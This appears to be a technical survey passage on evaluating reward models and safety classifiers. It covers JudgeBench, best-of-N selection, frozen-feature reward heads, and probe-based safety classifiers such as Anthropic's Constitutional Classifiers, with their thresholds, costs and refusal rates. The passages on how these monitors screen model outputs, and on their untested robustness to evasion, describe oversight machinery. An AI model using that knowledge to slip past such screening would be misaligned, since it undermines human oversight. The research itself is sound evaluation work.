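*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It has no safety category. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, style offers few clues about which is right. In Wang, He and colleagues' 2026 results, three older reward models scored between 58.4% and 63.8%. With 350 pairs, the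 sampling error is about 2.6 points, which is too large to separate them.

### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks the answer it scores highest, so a test needs a separate measure of that answer's quality. For mathematics, researchers can check whether the answer is correct. For open-ended answers, they often use a "golden" reward model, a stronger one whose scores they treat as the truth, as Sun, Shen and Ton did in their best-of-500 tests. A golden model can score any number of answers with little effort, but it also makes errors, and a reward model that makes the same ones will look better than it is.

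Researchers can also compare the two models' rankings of all N answers. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer *i*. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Like pairwise accuracy, it uses the whole ranking.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking a whole set of answers can differ greatly from its accuracy in picking the best one. Suppose a language model writes ten answers with true quality from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Reward model X ranks the worst answer first and the other nine in the correct order. Reward model Y ranks the best answer first and the other nine in reverse order.

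| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True quality, from highest to lowest reward | 1, 10, 9, 8, … 2 | 10, 1, 2, 3, … 9 |
| Pairs in the right order | 36 of 45 (80%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Quality of the chosen answer | 1 | 10 |

Real reward models are less extreme, but rare large errors have a similar effect. Suppose a reward model gives a hugely inflated score to 1% of answers. Only about 2% of pairs contain such an answer, so pairwise accuracy barely changes. But with 16 answers to choose from, there is a 15% chance that an answer with an inflated score gets chosen. With 500 answers, the chance is over 99%.

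Even without such errors, scoring the best response above several others is harder than scoring it above one. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting as a judge, scored 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% on best-of-N items in the RMB benchmark.

Benchmark accuracy can still predict well how good a reward model is at selecting answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from one language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They used a weak language model because a stronger one gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter much.

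Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Nine reward models from its own family, trained on similar prompts, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, yet all raised the average to about 60. Three built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct, had higher benchmark scores, from 69.4 to 72.9, and were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, but training with them raised the average only to 54.5–56.4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse training results.

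### Better selection with lower benchmark accuracy

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) found a much weaker link between accuracy and selection. It tests reward models that score answers about images and are built on frozen Qwen3-VL backbones of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each reward model is a linear head on the activations of one intermediate layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The head for the 2B backbone has 2,048 weights.

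The training pairs needed no human preference judgements. In each pair, the preferred answer was a caption from the web, and the rejected one was usually an altered copy of it. For instance, "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other copies had shuffled sentences or an ending from another caption, and a small share of the rejected captions belonged to a different image. The researchers used human labels only to choose which layer to read, using a benchmark called Multimodal RewardBench.

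The 32B head reached 72.4% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published figure of 65.8% for GPT-4o, and roughly matched GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. But heads with similar accuracy on one benchmark could still behave differently. Two 2B heads trained on different subsets of the altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

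The best-of-N tests used 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, including a set of 500 hard questions about photographs. On these questions, when the 8B model wrote the answers, the 2B head chose a correct one 77.6% of the time and the 8B head 74.0%, although the 8B head had the higher VL-RewardBench accuracy. Choosing the answer to which the untrained 2B backbone gave the highest probability worked about as well, at 76.0%, but that backbone had scored only 56.9% as a judge on VL-RewardBench. When the 2B model wrote the answers, the 8B head did better than the 2B head, consistent with their benchmark ranking.

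For captions, the researchers measured how many mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. The heads trained on altered captions gave no improvement over the language model's single default caption. The researchers then retrained the 2B head on the language models' own outputs. An automatic checker labelled sampled answers as right or wrong, which produced 3,462 new pairs. The caption figures below are averages over two sets of prompts and two caption-writing models:

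| Method of choosing the caption | Captions with an absent object | VL-RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default caption, no selection | 37% | – |
| 8B head trained on altered captions | 40% | 68.2% |
| 2B head retrained on checked outputs | 32% | 61.5% |
| Best possible choice from the 16 | 8% | – |

Retraining lowered the rate by 5.1 points compared with the default caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). Some of the training pairs came from the same sets of captions, which may have inflated the reduction. When the researchers left one set of prompts out of training and tested on it, the reduction was 4.1 points (1.1 to 6.9). When used to choose among generated images, a retrained 8B head raised the pass rate by 5.4 points over random choice.

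The detailed results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that the retrained head did worse on every reward benchmark. The 2B head fell from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench but rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%, on the reasoning part of another benchmark. One retrained 4B head gained a point on VL-RewardBench. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a head can improve at selection while getting worse on a major benchmark.

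This is probably because the two tasks involve different comparisons. In a further test, the researchers added altered copies to the sampled captions, and every scoring method ranked an original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But this ability helped little in finding the most truthful of 16 captions that differed in many ways at once. The retrained head had learned from real successes and failures of the models whose outputs it had to judge.

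The caption result is also weaker because the same object checker supplied the training labels and measured the outcome. The captions mentioned fewer absent objects, but they may not be more accurate in other respects. The experiments covered only one round of retraining and provide little evidence about safety. In Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias category, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%, but the researchers attribute these scores to answer length.

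### How safety classifiers are measured

A safety classifier has to decide about each text by itself, so its tests count right and wrong labels. Taking "unsafe" as the positive label, there are four possible outcomes: true positives (TP, unsafe text that the classifier flags), false positives (FP, safe text that it flags), false negatives (FN, unsafe text that it misses) and true negatives (TN, safe text that it passes). Three measures are common:

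- **F1** combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. It is their harmonic mean, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of safe texts that the classifier flags, FP / (FP + TN). It depends on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as unsafe, so a fair test fixes the threshold before looking at the test data.
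- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe text gets a higher harm score than a random safe one, with ties counting as half.

F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets with different shares of unsafe text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a classifier flags 80 of these along with 45 safe ones. Its recall is 80%, its precision 64%, its F1 0.71 and its false-positive rate 5%. If only 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate produce 495 false alarms, and F1 falls to 0.24. AUROC stays the same as long as the kinds of safe and unsafe text don't change.

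AUROC resembles pairwise accuracy, since both count correctly ordered pairs. The difference is that AUROC compares texts from different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these scores, and a developer treats a low reward as a sign of harm:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pairwise accuracy is 100%, because the safe answer scores higher than the unsafe one on both prompts. AUROC is only 0.75, because the safe answer to prompt 2 scores below the unsafe answer to prompt 1. Any threshold that catches both unsafe answers also flags a safe one, so the false-positive rate is at least 50%. Subtracting 4 from both scores for prompt 1 would give a perfect AUROC without changing pairwise accuracy or the best-of-N choice for either prompt. It would also leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged on pairs that share a prompt, so that loss does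 not favor scores that work with a single threshold.

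## How close do frozen features come to a fully trained reward model?

With the same language model and plenty of preference data, a head on frozen features falls well short of a fully trained reward model. In the most direct comparison, the gap is 5 to 8 points of pairwise accuracy. The gap shrinks or disappears when labels are few or unreliable, and a head on a frozen backbone can even outperform a fully trained model if it learns from better labels. Many published comparisons make frozen features look better than they are, because the trained models in them had very little data, or data for a different task.

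### The same backbone, frozen and trained

The fairest test keeps the backbone and the preference pairs the same and changes only whether training can alter the backbone. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran such a test, alongside their own method, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their backbone was Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model from Google. For one reward model, they froze the backbone as released and trained only a small nonlinear head. For another, they trained the backbone too. They trained both on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs.

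The researchers tested each reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot replies. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent:

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
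| 40,000 | Trained backbone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Trained backbone with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained backbone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Trained backbone with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On Unified-Feedback, increasing the training data from 40,000 to 400,000 preference pairs did not improve the frozen model, but it improved the fully trained one by 3.3 points. The gap between them grew from 4.9 points to 8.3. The frozen model's head had apparently learned all it could from those features by 40,000 pairs, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the gap, though a different layer or a larger head might have.

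The rows marked "text loss" show that ordinary training has a cost as well. A new head starts with random weights, so its first updates push the backbone in directions that have little to do with preferences. This can damage features that would have been useful on unfamiliar text. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the language model's original output layer and go on training it to produce the preferred answers:

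$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where α sets the weight of the second task. With 40,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 78.7%, a bigger improvement than ten times as much data brought. A standard trained reward model is therefore not the upper limit of what a backbone can do, and a frozen head that matches one may still be far from that limit.

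### When labels are few or unreliable

Sun and colleagues got results more favourable to freezing with a closely related backbone, Gemma-2B. They also froze it without any further training, but they used far fewer pairs, between 500 and 10,000, to train the heads. They compared two kinds of head, a three-layer neural network and boosted trees, with two reward models whose backbones were trained, one built on GPT-2 and the other on Gemma-2B with LoRA.

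The trees took 8 seconds and the neural network 28 seconds on a CPU, not counting the initial pass through the backbone, while GPT-2 took 879 seconds and Gemma-2B took 4,755 seconds on a GPU.

The prompts came from the Helpful and Harmless sets of Anthropic's HH data. Three language models wrote ten answers to each prompt. Golden reward models, not people, judged which answer in a pair was better. The researchers then introduced errors into about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of these judgements, more often when the two answers were similar in quality.

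The heads did better than the trained GPT-2 in every setting. Against the trained Gemma-2B, the results depended on the labels and the task:

- With very noisy labels or few pairs, the heads did as well or better, and their results varied less from run to run.
- On the Harmless set, they kept up with Gemma-2B throughout.
- On the Helpful set, they fell behind, because Gemma-2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

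A small head has less capacity to memorise wrong labels, which probably explains its advantage when there are many of them. Real preference data may be noisy enough for this to matter. The agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's HH data implies that annotators disagree with the majority 25% to 37% of the time. That range is closer to the 30% and 40% noise settings than to the 5% one.

The short training times also make it practical to train several heads and average their scores. Sun and colleagues found that averaging ten heads improved performance substantially, though the benefit was smaller when only 5% of the labels were wrong.

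The simulated labels are the main weakness of this study. The added errors depended only on how close two answers were in quality, whereas people also make systematic errors, such as favouring longer answers. A golden reward model is also normally a scoring layer on a language model's hidden states, so its judgements may be easier for another such layer to reproduce than a person's would be.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) justifies its linear reward model by comparing it with a fully trained GPT-2 on Anthropic's HH data, where the linear model reached 66% accuracy and GPT-2 reached 62%. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline. Kirin's heads on a much newer backbone scored about the same as these two models, between 61.5% and 64.9%.

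Small datasets also shape the results of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, who trained on only 1,000 pairs per task. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a large dictionary of directions:

$$\hat h = \sum_{j} f_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction and $f_j$ is how strongly it is present. Training keeps most of the $f_j$ at zero, in the hope that each direction will match a recognisable feature of the text. SparseRM then works in three steps:

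1. It counts how often each direction is active in preferred answers and in rejected ones. It keeps the 128 directions that most favour the preferred answers and the 128 that most favour the rejected ones.
2. It takes the inner product of an answer's hidden state with each of these directions, which gives 256 numbers.
3. A small neural network turns the 256 numbers into a score.

The main backbone was Gemma-2-9B-it, which SparseRM kept frozen, training only 0.13 million weights. The four baselines adapted the backbone with LoRA, training between 39 and 108 million weights. SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and beat most of the baselines on two safety datasets. But the baselines were trained on only 1,000 pairs, which is very little data for tens of millions of weights, so we can't tell from these results how SparseRM would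 compare with a reward model trained on a normal amount.

The sparse autoencoder also adds little to accuracy. A head on the full hidden state did as well, and one on random directions was only 1 to 3 points worse:

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

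Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more reliable on answers a language model writes during its own training. They used each reward model to filter preference pairs, then trained the language model on the pairs that remained. The trained model favoured the better answer in 79.9% of SafeRLHF test pairs with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7% with the full hidden state and 78.1% with no filter. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so SparseRM's advantage is not well established.

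In their comparison of losses, they tested training a classifier to tell winning answers from losing ones. On SafeRLHF, this gave an accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 94.0% for the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun, Shen and Ton had found that classifiers generally did better, but their labels came from a reward model.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses as few as 130 examples and no trained scoring layer. The method works on attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer of a language model. The model first reads example answers, each with a question about whether it meets some criterion. The researchers record the average output of every attention head at the last token, and a search procedure selects the most useful heads. To score a new answer, they insert the stored averages at those heads and ask the model whether the answer meets the criterion.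 The reward is the probability that it replies "Yes". The model's weights stay as released, but inserting the averages changes its hidden states.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the backbone, this method scored 77.2% overall on RewardBench. LoRA training on the same 130 examples scored 73.6%, and asking the model to choose the better answer scored 72.0%. With only 12 examples, the method still scored 76.1%. But reward models are normally trained on far more than 130 examples. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model of similar size, averages 93.1% on RewardBench, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). The backbones differ, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 16 points. The few-shot method is useful when a developer has a new criterion and very little data, but otherwise it is no substitute for a trained reward model.

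### When the head has better labels

Multi-Head ProbeRM reports a frozen model beating trained ones when both have plenty of data. This is weaker evidence for frozen features than it appears, because the backbone was already adapted to preferences and the heads were trained on labels that the trained models did not have.

After adapting Qwen3 on 95,017 preference pairs and freezing it, Wang and colleagues had two stronger language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, grade both answers in 9,400 of those pairs. The graders followed 25 criteria, five for each head, which GPT-6.1-Sol had drawn up with 70 preference pairs as its starting point. Each linear head learned to predict the average of the two grades for one quality:

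$$s_k = 1 + 4\,\sigma(w_k\cdot z + b_k)$$

where *z* is the standardised representation. The sigmoid keeps every score between 1 and 5.

Three of the four test sets were RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. The fourth, xf-edu-preference, has 1,000 pairs of answers from educational software, with teachers choosing the better one. The strongest conventional reward model in the comparison was an 8B Skywork model built on Llama 3.1:

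| Test set | ProbeRM 4B | ProbeRM 8B | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68.19% | 69.51% | 71.48% |
| JudgeBench | 61.45% | 65.32% | 60.81% |
| RM-Bench | 72.96% | 73.00% | 70.00% |
| xf-edu-preference | 61.50% | 64.40% | 56.50% |
| Mean | 66.02% | 68.06% | 64.70% |

Skywork has a different backbone and different training data, so this table can't show what the heads contribute. Wang and colleagues' control experiments are more informative because they all use Qwen3. These are means over the same four test sets:

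| Backbone | Scoring layer | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-adapted | Its own reward head, trained on pairs | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| Frozen as it came | Five heads, trained on grades | 64.68% | 66.00% |
| Preference-adapted | One head, trained on average grades | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Preference-adapted | Five heads, trained on grades | 66.02% | 68.06% |

The most surprising result, in the first two rows, is that heads on the original Qwen3, which Wang and colleagues had not trained on preferences, beat a reward model with a trained Qwen3 backbone by about 3.5 points at both sizes. Besides the labels, the heads had two small advantages. Using only the last layer instead of six lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and using one head instead of five lowered it by 0.2 to 1.1.

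Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the grades. Five grades from two strong language models provide much more information about an answer than a single choice between it and another. Training the whole backbone on the grades and, separately, fitting the same heads to preference pairs alone could confirm this. Without those experiments, the results show that frozen features can work well with detailed labels, but not that freezing a backbone is as good as training it.

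Another experiment tested whether the heads respond to the right qualities. A language model edited 200 good answers to make them worse in one respect at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. Each kind of damage lowered the matching score more than the other scores. Making answers less clear lowered the clarity score by an average of 0.93 points, while adding factual errors lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15. The accuracy score did not fall in 24 of the 200 cases. The edits may not have been equally severe, but the small drop in accuracy scores fits the concern that fluent falsehoods, like the one in the mitochondria example, are hard to detect from hidden states.

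Multi-Head ProbeRM is much faster than reward models that write out an evaluation before giving a verdict, such as AutoRubric. It scored all four test sets in 1,351 seconds at 4B and 1,997 at 8B, while AutoRubric took 23,668 and 41,233 seconds. But the 8B version took 11% to 23% longer than four conventional reward models of about the same size, which finished in 1,626 to 1,806 seconds. Freezing the backbone saves training time, but scoring a new answer still requires running the whole network.

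That cost disappears if the head reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Guo, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Reward Inside the Model*, built a linear reward model of this type for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. The language model stays frozen as released. For each token *t*, the head reads the hidden states of every layer and computes a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of a solution is the weighted average

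$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

so the head can give more weight to the tokens that matter most, such as those near the final answer. It has at most 300,000 trained weights. The labels record whether each solution reached the correct answer, with eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems per dataset.

The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over three language models and over choices among 4, 16 and 64 solutions. Eurus and Skywork are conventional reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

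| Reward model | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on hidden states | 57.5% | 89.0% | 72.8% |
| Skywork, as released | 52.9% | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| Eurus, as released | 51.0% | 84.8% | 46.5% |
| Eurus, trained further on these tasks | 50.8% | 88.2% | 66.9% |

Most of the competing reward models had not been trained on solutions from the models they were judging, which greatly affects the comparison. On AQuA-RAT, a single solution by Ministral-8B was correct 56.6% of the time. Using the released version of Eurus to choose among 64 solutions lowered accuracy to 27.2%. Training Eurus further on the task raised it to 70.8%, and the linear head reached 78.0%. Most of the difference between the head and the released Eurus therefore came from the training data. The remaining seven points may arise because Ministral-8B's hidden states contain information about its confidence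 in its solutions, or just because Eurus was trained less effectively.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* also supports the importance of matching data, since its heads became better at choosing captions after training on the language models' own mistakes. Guo and colleagues did not train the answering model as a reward model, so their results don't show how much freezing hurt performance. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is also a more definite target than a person's preference.

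### Is harmlessness easier to read than helpfulness?

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that frozen features are better suited to judging harmlessness than helpfulness. Other evidence is mixed. SparseRM scored over 90% on two safety datasets with only 1,000 training pairs each, whereas heads typically score 60–65% on general preference data. But it did equally well on truthfulness, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on helpfulness. The training and test pairs for each dataset also came from the same narrow source, and a head that has to learn only one kind of distinction may do well whether or not that distinction concerns safety.

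*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) provides indirect evidence from small models with trained backbones. Pan trained a separate 400-million-parameter model for each of three RewardBench categories. The safety model scored 89.3%, 3.5 points below a 70-billion-parameter reward model, while the chat model scored 78.8%, 10.9 points below it. Judging safety may therefore require a less capable backbone than judging chat. However, Pan's models received both answers at once, unlike the larger model, and the chat category had little good training data. An older reward model of the same size as Pan's scored higher on chat (82.8%) than on safety (73.4%).

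If the difference is real, it may be because harmful answers have more in common with each other than helpful ones do. Instructions for arson and for poisoning share a dangerous purpose, whereas a good poem and a good tax calculation have little in common. A head with fixed weights is best at judging a quality that appears along the same directions whatever the subject. SparseRM scored 93.0% on SafeRLHF with random directions, which is consistent with a strong signal that is easy to find, although it also scored 90.7% on TruthfulQA with random directions.

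*Activation Reward Models* similarly explains its gains on safety by arguing that a few examples can define a safety task but not a field as varied as mathematics. Its text results don't support this. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method improved on simply asking the model by 2.1 points for safety, 6.6 for ordinary chat and 8.2 for reasoning. Its image results fit the explanation better, with accuracy rising from 79.6% to 98.2% for safety and only from 57.0% to 59.6% for mathematics.

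Easier test pairs could also produce the pattern. If the better answer is obvious, a simple head will find it and training the backbone will add little. Sun and colleagues used the same label error rates for both tasks, so cleaner harmlessness labels can't explain the pattern, but the better answer may still have been easier to identify in the harmlessness pairs. Safety pairs are not always easy. Safety had the second-lowest average score of the RewardBench categories, according to Pan, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.7% on it, compared with 94.7% on chat and 96.7% on reasoning. RewardBench makes its safety category harder by including harmless questions that sound alarming, which may be less common in ordinary harmlessness data.

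Refusals may be the simplest explanation. Companies train chat models to decline dangerous requests, often in stock phrases, so a refusal is easy to recognise from the hidden states. If the preferred answer in most harmlessness pairs is a refusal, a head can score well by detecting refusals and learn little about harm. It would wrongly prefer a refusal to a proper answer when a question only sounds dangerous, and would have no basis for choosing between two answers that comply.

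Testing heads on pairs without refusals would help to separate this explanation from a general signal of harm, but Sun and colleagues report no such test. Huo and colleagues probe for harmlessness in reward models that have already had preference training, and they don't compare frozen and trained backbones. If the golden reward model for harmlessness mostly rewarded refusals, any head could have reproduced its labels easily, and the match with the trained Gemma-2B might not hold for human judgements of harm.

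## How is safety classified from the same kind of features?

A safety head can use the same hidden states as a reward head and be the same size, but it learns from a label on each text instead of a choice between two texts. On several benchmarks, such heads come within a few points of guard models, which are language models trained specifically for safety classification. They also need very little extra computation if the model they protect has already produced the hidden states. The main difficulty is finding a fixed threshold that works across all prompts and raises very few false alarms.

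### One label for each text

Let *y* be 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one. A linear safety head usually learns from the cross-entropy loss, shown here above the Bradley–Terry loss for a preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} = -\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(w\cdot(h^+-h^-)\big)$$

Both are forms of logistic regression. The constant *b* and any feature that depends only on the prompt cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss but not in the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a safe answer has a raw score, $w\cdot h+b$, of −1. The predicted probability of harm is then 0.27 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.31. Adding 4 to every score would raise that probability to 0.95 and the cross-entropy loss to 3.05, but it would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. Cross-entropy training therefore fixes the zero point of the scale.

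The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset records which of two answers is safer and also labels each answer as safe or unsafe. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained safety heads on 20,000 of the safe-or-unsafe labels. They ignored the comparisons because a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is safe.

### From pruned models to learned pooling

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) is an early example with current language models. They removed the upper layers of small language models and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state from the remaining layers. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the classifier had 897 weights and reached an F1 of 0.95 on unsafe prompts, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. It outperformed GPT-4o after 15 training examples.

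The paper calls the classifier penalised logistic regression, but the code used scikit-learn's RidgeClassifier, which minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. A bigger problem is that all the safe prompts came from a dataset of real conversations and all the unsafe ones from a separate dataset. A classifier could do well by learning to tell the two datasets apart, and only the new classifiers were trained on them. The benefit of intermediate layers was also small. Given enough examples, classifiers using Qwen's fifth, twelfth and last layers all reached 0.95.

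BeaverTails is a harder test because its safe and unsafe answers come from the same collection. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a six-layer neural head with 12.6 million weights on top of Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 82.7% on this dataset. Among the guard models, LlamaGuard2 scored 71.8%, WildGuard 84.4% and MD-Judge 86.7%. The same kind of head reached 99.1% on WildJailbreak, so a high F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

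Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested how much the pooling method matters. Their heads use the hidden states of every token at every layer of a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. The simplest takes a fixed average or maximum, the second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the third uses small attention modules. The table gives F1 in percent for classifying prompts:

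| Classifier | Trained weights | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat, trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Attention | 35 million | 88.6 | 84.5 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.9 | – | 70.8 |

Better pooling helped most on unfamiliar data. When heads trained on WildGuardMix were tested on ToxicChat, the best one did slightly better than WildGuard, while those with fixed pooling did much worse. Meyoyan and Del Corro caution that the classifiers in this comparison differ in their training data as well as their design.

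The heads were also faster than WildGuard. Llama took 26 milliseconds per prompt on its own, 40 with the attention head attached, and 100 when WildGuard screened the prompt first. Peak memory was 7 gigabytes with the head and 21 with WildGuard. Llama wrote only one token in each run, so the head would add proportionally less time to a full reply.

### Reusing the protected model's computation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and restricted content. Running one as a separate model is expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper classifiers that reuse the protected model's hidden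 states.

The researchers trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Some classifiers were linear probes on the frozen model. Others used a retrained copy of the model's last layer or layers and shared the rest of the model. For comparison, the researchers also trained smaller, separate models. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the low rates that matter in practice.

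| Classifier | Extra computation, relative to the protected model | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average hidden state | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than one costing 25% |

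The compute figures for the methods that reuse the model are mostly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential. The paper's summary describes the better linear probes as comparable to the 2% classifier. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve the results. The test prompts were not designed to evade these particular classifiers, so the results may not hold against people who try to evade them.

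The moving average makes short dangerous passages in long prompts easier to detect. At each token, its new value is half the current token's score plus half the average's previous value, and the prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches. Suppose ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is 0.06, but the moving average peaks at 0.95.

A probe can also act as a first filter. If it uses 0.1% as much computation as the protected model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the total for harmless prompts averages 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the protected model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such filters could cut the largest classifier's computation more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

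Anthropic later built a system for live traffic on this principle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that checks Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states as the model writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

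The abstracts of two versions of the paper give different figures. The fuller version reports a fortyfold cost reduction and a refusal rate of 0.05%, while the ICLR conference abstract reports a 5.4-fold reduction and 0.036%. Both compare costs with the same single large classifier, but the conference figures describe an earlier two-stage system without a probe:

| System | Computation, previous generation = 100 | Refusals on production traffic |
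|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single large classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe therefore cut the system's compute by a factor of about eight but slightly increased refusals. The fuller version also compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Its own implementation of the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so much of that improvement didn't come from the probe.

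The probe has to score each token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. With an ordinary loss, the harmless opening of a harmful exchange would count as harmful. The researchers therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ and weight each position's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \omega_t\,\text{CE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

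where CE is the cross-entropy loss. A position with an average score of 3 has about 1,100 times the weight of one with −4, so the probe can rate an opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

In an offline test, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 detected harmful exchanges almost as well as the Haiku classifier when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Their mistakes differed enough that combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

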